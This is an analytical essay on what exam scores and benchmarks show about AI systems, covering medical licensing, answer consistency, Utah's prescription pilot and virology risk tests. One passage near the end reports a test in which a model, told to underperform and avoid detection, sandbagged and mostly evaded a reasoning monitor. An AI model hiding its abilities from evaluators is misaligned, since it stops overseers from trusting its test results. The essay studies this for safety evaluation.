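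On the 2025 exam, each model got between 14 and 16 of the 400 questions wrong. Choosing four contraindicated options would have been enough to fail, and those totals don't show how many of the wrong answers were contraindicated. A reader needs that count to know whether a model passed the whole exam.

A high exam score can include mistakes that few medical students would make, so the number of such mistakes seems to matter. Liu and colleagues found that each model missed between 7 and 11 of the 437 questions that at least 90 percent of medical students had answered correctly. The models sometimes confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans, which could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. They also had trouble deciding what to do first in complicated cases, and sometimes chose several options when only one was correct.

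*The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options* reports a smaller test that directly measured whether models could identify contraindicated options. In October 2024, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4 answered 15 text questions from the Japanese exam that included such options. After answering each question, the models had to say which option was contraindicated.

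| Model, questions in Japanese | Correct answers | Contraindicated options identified |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

o1 answered every question correctly and still failed to recognize two of the dangerous options. Its correct answers don't guarantee that it would warn a doctor who was about to choose one of those two. The test is also far too small to establish that o1 is safe. With no errors in 15 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 18 percent. (The 3/n rule gives 20, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

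The official rule has the same weakness. By this calculation, even a candidate who avoids the contraindicated option in all 10 questions could still choose one about a quarter of the time on similar questions. The exam board can accept this because the candidate has spent six years in medical school and will begin practice under supervision. Medical educators in Japan have nonetheless called for research into whether the rule identifies people who are unfit to be doctors, as intended.

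An AI developer would need to test the system on many more cases in which a dangerous mistake is possible. Showing that the system makes that mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases takes about 3,000 of them. In at least some, the system should write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, because at work it could recommend something dangerous that no exam writer thought to include.

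### Being right every time

A human candidate answers each exam question once, but an AI system at work gets almost the same question thousands of times. If its answers to that question are usually right but sometimes wrong, both its exam score and each patient's treatment depend partly on luck.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, that measures how consistently models answer easy questions. It contains 544 text and image prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers tested 18 models, and the top five did as follows.

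| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a family | 100% |
| Right every time in a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

These models could solve at least one problem in every family, so they failed by not repeating a success. If a model gets each attempt right 98 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated, it gets four in a row right 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴), which is close to the best model's result. If the same number of errors had all fallen in a few families that the model always got wrong, it would have been right every time in about 98 percent of all families.

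The difference matters even more for a job with many steps. At 98 percent accuracy per step, a system completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67 percent of the time, unless it or someone else catches and fixes the mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* uses single questions and answers, so it doesn't measure how well models recover from their own errors.

Its results also don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, in May or June 2026, and the failure would seem absurd to a person. This makes the benchmark useful for finding weaknesses, but its questions are harder for models than a random sample of everyday ones. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models have made significant progress on the benchmark in six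 months, and invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong.

People might not score higher than 92 percent either. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, but a tired person might still get some wrong. The types of errors are more useful to a regulator than the overall score. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Three of the four models in the Japanese study also did significantly worse on questions with images. A regulator could reasonably allow a system to handle text but require a person to read the scans.

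### When the wording changes

Patients describe the same problem in different words, so a system also needs to give the right answer however they ask. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested more than 20 models on rewordings that kept the meaning of each question. For each question, they calculated A, the share of wordings that the model answered correctly. Over k randomly chosen wordings:

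Chance of being right at least once = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Chance of being right every time = Aᵏ

A model's score is the average of its results over all the questions. Two hypothetical models with the same average accuracy could have very different scores.

| | Average accuracy | Right at least once in five | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
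| Model D, right 80% of the time on every question | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Model D is better for a programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works. A patient who gets five different answers about a drug can't tell which one is right, so Model C is safer, especially if the developer can identify the questions it always gets wrong and send them to a doctor.

Such reversals are common among real models. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points. In about half the pairs, one model was more often right on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more often right on all five. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy on a test of using software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on being right all five times but 6.8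 points lower on being right at least once.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't fully reveal the problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, two attempts by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent when it was different. A developer who asks each question five times in the same words will therefore usually overestimate how reliable the system is for the public. The gap may be smaller for the systems a regulator is likely to consider, because most of the models in this study were small or answered without extended reasoning. The developer can measure the gap for its own system in the same way.

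### Better than the care people would otherwise get

The alternative to an AI system is imperfect care or none at all. Someone who needs a prescription renewed may otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, follow advice from a website or stop taking the drug. Suppose these alternatives harm 3 percent of patients and the system would harm 1 percent. If a regulator rejects the system because it requires a harm rate of 0.1 percent or less, 20,000 more patients per million are harmed than if it had allowed the system. These harms are easy to overlook because patients don't file complaints about advice they never received.

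Licensing boards don't demand such a low error rate from people. They license graduates who got about 60 percent of the exam questions right, and they accept that good doctors make mistakes. It seems inconsistent to refuse a system that makes fewer mistakes. On this view, a system should be judged by whether its care or advice is better than what people would otherwise get.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't make an exam percentile a sound basis for permission. An exam percentile compares a model with examinees on exam questions. To apply the argument, a regulator would need to compare the system with the care that particular patients actually receive, using those patients' outcomes. Once somebody has measured the harm from that care, the regulator still has a threshold that the system must beat, but its level is based on what people do.

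A study of whether an AI system should be allowed to do a doctor's work has to compare the system with what patients would otherwise use. For some patients that is a specialist, and for others it is a search engine or nothing. A system could be worse than a specialist but much better than nothing, so a single comparison with the average doctor could be wrong for both groups. The study also needs to measure outcomes such as deaths, hospital admissions and missed doses. Agreement with doctors is a weaker measure, because a system that copies their mistakes would score well on it.

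Ideally, researchers would assign patients at random to the system or to their usual care, so that the two groups are alike at the start. They would also need a lot of patients. If usual care seriously harms 1 percent of them, and the researchers want to rule out that the system harms more than 1.5 percent, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200

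The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of succeeding if the system is exactly as safe as usual care. Rarer harms or a smaller acceptable difference require an even larger study.

Current comparisons of AI systems with doctors fall well short of the evidence needed to let a system do licensed work. OpenAI's o1 diagnosed 76 real emergency cases more accurately than doctors did. This is encouraging, but the study measured diagnoses, not what happened to patients who relied on them. Even if none of o1's answers in the 76 cases had been dangerous, its rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 4 percent. A system's lead over doctors can also shrink or disappear when a patient or doctor has to decide what to ask it and whether to follow its advice.

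If a rule compares an AI system only with the alternative, the standard falls as ordinary care gets worse. If a health service closes its clinics because a cheap system has arrived, the alternative becomes no care at all, and almost any system is better than that. Average harm can also fall while one group becomes worse off. If a system prevents 20,000 harms overall but regularly gives the wrong dose to people with kidney disease, those people have good reason to object.

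The two standards work best together. The harm people suffer now is the best guide to how strict the overall threshold should be, and a fixed limit on critical errors protects patients where current care is poor. People will still disagree about what to do before the evidence exists. Those who favour a strict threshold want the developer to prove safety first, while those who favour comparison with current care point out that patients come to harm in the meantime. One compromise is to let the system work under supervision, so doctors can catch its errors while researchers count them.

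### Utah's pilot and proposals to license AI

Utah has tried a version of this compromise. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections and medicines for pain or ADHD. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one.

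Those reviews could catch a system that fails often, but they can't show that serious errors are rare. By the 3/n rule, if doctors find no errors in 250 renewals for one class of drug, the error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or 12,000 in a million. Combining the classes would lower that upper limit, but only for the average across them, and a system might handle blood pressure drugs well and thyroid drugs badly.

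The limits on the pilot's scope probably do more for safety. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the system mainly has to check for changes, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine that interacts with the old one. The pilot also excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, which rules out some of the worst possible mistakes. To judge whether the pilot leaves patients better off, researchers would need to compare its patients with similar people who renewed through a clinic, counting those who ran out of their medicine and those who got the wrong one.

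The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, clears or authorizes it. This would combine two normally separate kinds of control, since states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices. The bill doesn't set a required exam score or a maximum error rate, so the states and the FDA would still have to decide how safe the system must be.

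### What else a licence would have to cover

To get a licence, a person normally needs a degree, supervised practice and good character as well as an exam pass. The exam may not cover all the knowledge the job needs. Hwang and colleagues note that the general paper for reactor operators doesn't cover a plant's own regulations, technical specifications or emergency procedures. Even passing all 14 of their exam papers would not show that a model can respond correctly to an alarm in a particular control room. They propose using such a model to assist a licensed operator, who would keep the authority to decide.

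Some of these requirements have a fairly close equivalent for AI. Supervised practice could become a period in which the system makes recommendations and a licensed person makes the decisions. A test at each hospital or plant could check whether the system knows the local rules. Good character is harder to adapt. A board looks at a person's past conduct because it expects the person to behave similarly in future, and because someone who could lose a licence has a reason to be careful. A model has no career to lose, so the board would have to hold the developer or the hospital responsible.

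Unlike a doctor, an AI model can also be changed overnight by its developer after the exam. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the extended reasoning mode in Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 3 percentage points. But the models became more reliable on 25 percent of the questions and less reliable on 32 percent, and the share they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. A regulator who saw only the average could miss most of that change.

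A system's performance also depends on parts outside the model. The reactor researchers found that the best way to divide the engineering handbooks into passages changed after the model had further training. A licence should therefore apply to a specific version of the whole system, including its instructions and the documents it can search. After a significant change, the developer should test the system again on new cases, because a system adjusted until it passes the old ones may do worse on new patients.

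The board would also need a way to withdraw permission. Suspending a model stops every copy at once. That is the right response to a dangerous error they all share, but it could leave a million people without a prescription renewal on the same day, whereas colleagues can usually take over a suspended doctor's patients. Before granting permission, the board should ask who would do the work if the system had to stop, and whether enough people would still know how to do it.

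## When the test measures a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Its results look much like exam results, with a percentage, a rank among experts or a threshold that the model has or hasn't crossed, and they can be misread in the same ways. But a developer running this kind of test hopes for a low score, while a hospital testing an AI system before using it on patients hopes for a high one. The serious mistake in a dangerous-capability test is to miss something the model can do, whereas in licensing it is to pass a system that isn't good enough.

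### Ahead of most experts with most answers wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and the test taker has to pick out the true statements about it from a list of four to ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, gives results for 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1 percent. A score of 30.8 percent was at the 78th percentile.

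A model that scored 31 percent would therefore outrank more than three-quarters of these experts despite getting more than two-thirds of the questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 percent. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 48.44 percent and still beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 36.4 percent.

The experts' VCT scores look low partly because the marking is strict. A response earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 23 percent. Someone who judges 91 percent of statements correctly would score about 57 percent, close to Astra's result. So the experts know far more than their 22 percent score suggests,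 and Astra's lead over them is smaller on individual statements than on whole questions.

Neither the percentage nor the rank shows whether a model could help someone cause harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. An attacker would also need equipment, materials and practical skill, and would have to complete a long series of steps. The test doesn't measure whether a beginner could turn a correct answer into a working experiment.

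A reader should also check which questions the developer used. OpenAI's version has 322 questions. The Beam report counts 279 in the full benchmark and leaves out the 172 that need images. Experts averaged 21.1 percent on the remaining 107.

### How OpenAI turns expert scores into thresholds

OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices, and uses four tests of that knowledge, each with a threshold taken from experts' results.

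| Test | Experts | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 virology experts | 31%, about the 80th percentile | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54%, the 80th percentile | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | 48.44% | 63.46% |

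The thresholds aren't equally demanding. The 80 percent on the tacit knowledge test is what the experts would score if they submitted their most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than a typical member's. For example, if five experts are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. A model could outscore nearly every individual expert and still fall below a consensus threshold.

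Small groups also make the thresholds imprecise. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the standard error of the 80th percentile is about 12 percentile points. Astra's leads of 12 percentage points on that test and almost 25 on the VCT make it less likely that a different group of experts would have reversed either result.

The last column reverses a rule from licensing exams, which give no credit for blank answers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests about biology, so a refusal may hide knowledge that a user could extract with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safety training. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. Astra falls below the threshold if those 16 count as wrong (63 percent), but not if the tester drops them (86 percent) or counts them as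 correct (90 percent).

OpenAI uses the 90 percent figure because it wants an upper limit on what the model knows. It also warns that large jumps in such scores mostly reflect more refusals, not more knowledge. Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, works better. OpenAI reports such results for its tests of more advanced biology.

Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution and keeps the corresponding safeguards in place. OpenAI therefore doesn't require a model to cross all four thresholds to treat it as High, unlike an exam that requires candidates to pass every section. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion about Astra.

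The next level up, "Critical", is for models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Astra fell short on all four current tests for this level, which ask models to predict the results of biological experiments. OpenAI set the thresholds for these tests mainly from expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them, and says that setting them is difficult. This resembles the Angoff method for setting exam passing scores, but Angoff judges have usually met many borderline candidates. Nobody has yet seen a model that could do what the Critical level describes, so these experts have much less to base their estimates on.

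### How Anthropic decided on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use a known kind of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several automated tests, only some of which compare the model with people.

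| Test | Standard for a notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Experts' average, 22.1% | 58% |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |
| Two long virology tasks | Fixed score of 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

A model that scored 27 percent on the VCT would pass Anthropic's mark but not OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses the experts' average and OpenAI uses roughly their 80th percentile. The choice of mark mattered more when models scored close to the experts' scores. Now that leading models score above 55 percent, the VCT can't show how close a model is to either company's higher level of risk.

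Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had, so it uses automatic filters to watch for dangerous requests, limits who can get exemptions from those filters, pays people who report weaknesses, and protects the model against theft. In a headline, "CB-1 capabilities" therefore refers to a precautionary decision. Test scores are part of the evidence for that decision, but nobody has shown that a novice could make a weapon with the model.

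The decision on CB-2 depended much more on people who worked with the model. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with its help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

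The reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others let them carry over into later work. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses stop the model from replacing a rare specialist, although it matched the top human performers on the RNA test. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for deciding this.

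That is a reasonable use of the evidence, since a two-hour task with a clear score can't measure judgement over a long project. But it makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. A small panel can disagree, as the chemists did. A low rating may also mean that the expert didn't get the best out of the model, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experienced researchers.

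Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, likewise treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. Even so, Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic introduced for its strongest models, while Opus 5, a weaker model, had lighter ones. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which safeguards a model has.

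### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether models help beginners is to give beginners a model and watch them work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that doesn't cause disease.

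The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

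Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. When the researchers divided the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of 22. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

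The modest benefit needs an explanation because Hong and colleagues had picked the models partly for their strong VCT scores. Experts write the VCT questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

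These results don't settle how much a current model would help. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A newer model might make fewer of the errors that held people back in cloning, and people with more practice might get more out of it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A repeat with newer models would need many more people, easier tasks or a longer period, or it could again end with too few successes to compare.

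### Why the costly mistake is the opposite one

Several choices that make a test fair or cautious for licensed work make a dangerous-capability test too lenient.

| Situation | Test for licensed work | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | Count it as wrong | Count it as correct, or test a version that doesn't refuse |
| It succeeds in only some attempts | Treat it as unreliable | Treat it as capable |
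| Different prompts give different scores | Use prompts that ordinary users would write | Use the best prompt that skilled testers can find |
| The evidence is unclear | Withhold permission | Keep the safeguards |

Someone trying to cause harm can ask again after a failed attempt, whereas a patient needs the right advice every time. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88 percent of the time, even though an average of 10 percent would make it look harmless.

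In Anthropic's RNA test, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction. But Anthropic's higher standard requires the model's average to beat the best person, so one outstanding attempt isn't enough to meet it. An average is suitable for comparing models, but a tester who wants to rule out a capability should also look at the best attempt. Even a model that failed all eight attempts could have a success rate as high as 31 percent, by the same calculation as for a perfect exam score.

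A score that counts one success in several attempts still gives only an upper limit on the danger, because the success helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked. A novice in a laboratory may need weeks to discover that an answer didn't work, and may then blame their own technique.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Licence candidates have no reason to do this. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately failed. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A low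 score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than a high score is that it has it, because hiding knowledge is easier than faking it.

Leaning towards caution also has drawbacks. Anthropic's expanded safeguards restrict some biology that legitimate researchers use, for example to study diseases. If developers treated every ambiguous result as a danger, they would block a lot of useful work for little gain in safety. Counting refusals as correct can also exaggerate a model's ability, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. These drawbacks justify replacing a rough upper limit with a better test when one becomes available, but not assuming that a model is safe because it failed under a weak prompt.

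### When a comparison with people is still needed

A developer can use a fixed threshold to decide when to apply safeguards. But measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

Suppose 50 of 100 beginners complete a task with only the internet, and 55 of 100 complete it with the internet and a model. On a second task, the numbers are 1 and 11. The model adds more successes on the second task, although fewer people complete it. Tested alone, the model might score the same on both tasks.

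The apparent size of the effect also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was equivalent to 66 successes per 1,000 novices, so this ratio would raise the number to about 87, with an interval from 45 to 155. How much those extra successes matter depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do, neither of which a laboratory trial measures.

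The right comparison group depends on the threat. It is novices with internet access for CB-1 or OpenAI's High level, and world-leading specialists for CB-2. The 36 virology experts who took the VCT are neither, so a model's rank among them doesn't directly show how it compares with either group.

Anthropic came closer to the comparison needed for CB-2 with an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a generalist's missing expertise. But all five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how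 large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this.

The comparison group also needs to stay the same over time. Suppose each of three new models makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. Each increase looks modest, but with the third model novices are about 2.2 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first. A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could approve all three without noticing the total increase, so at least one group in each trial should work without any AI.
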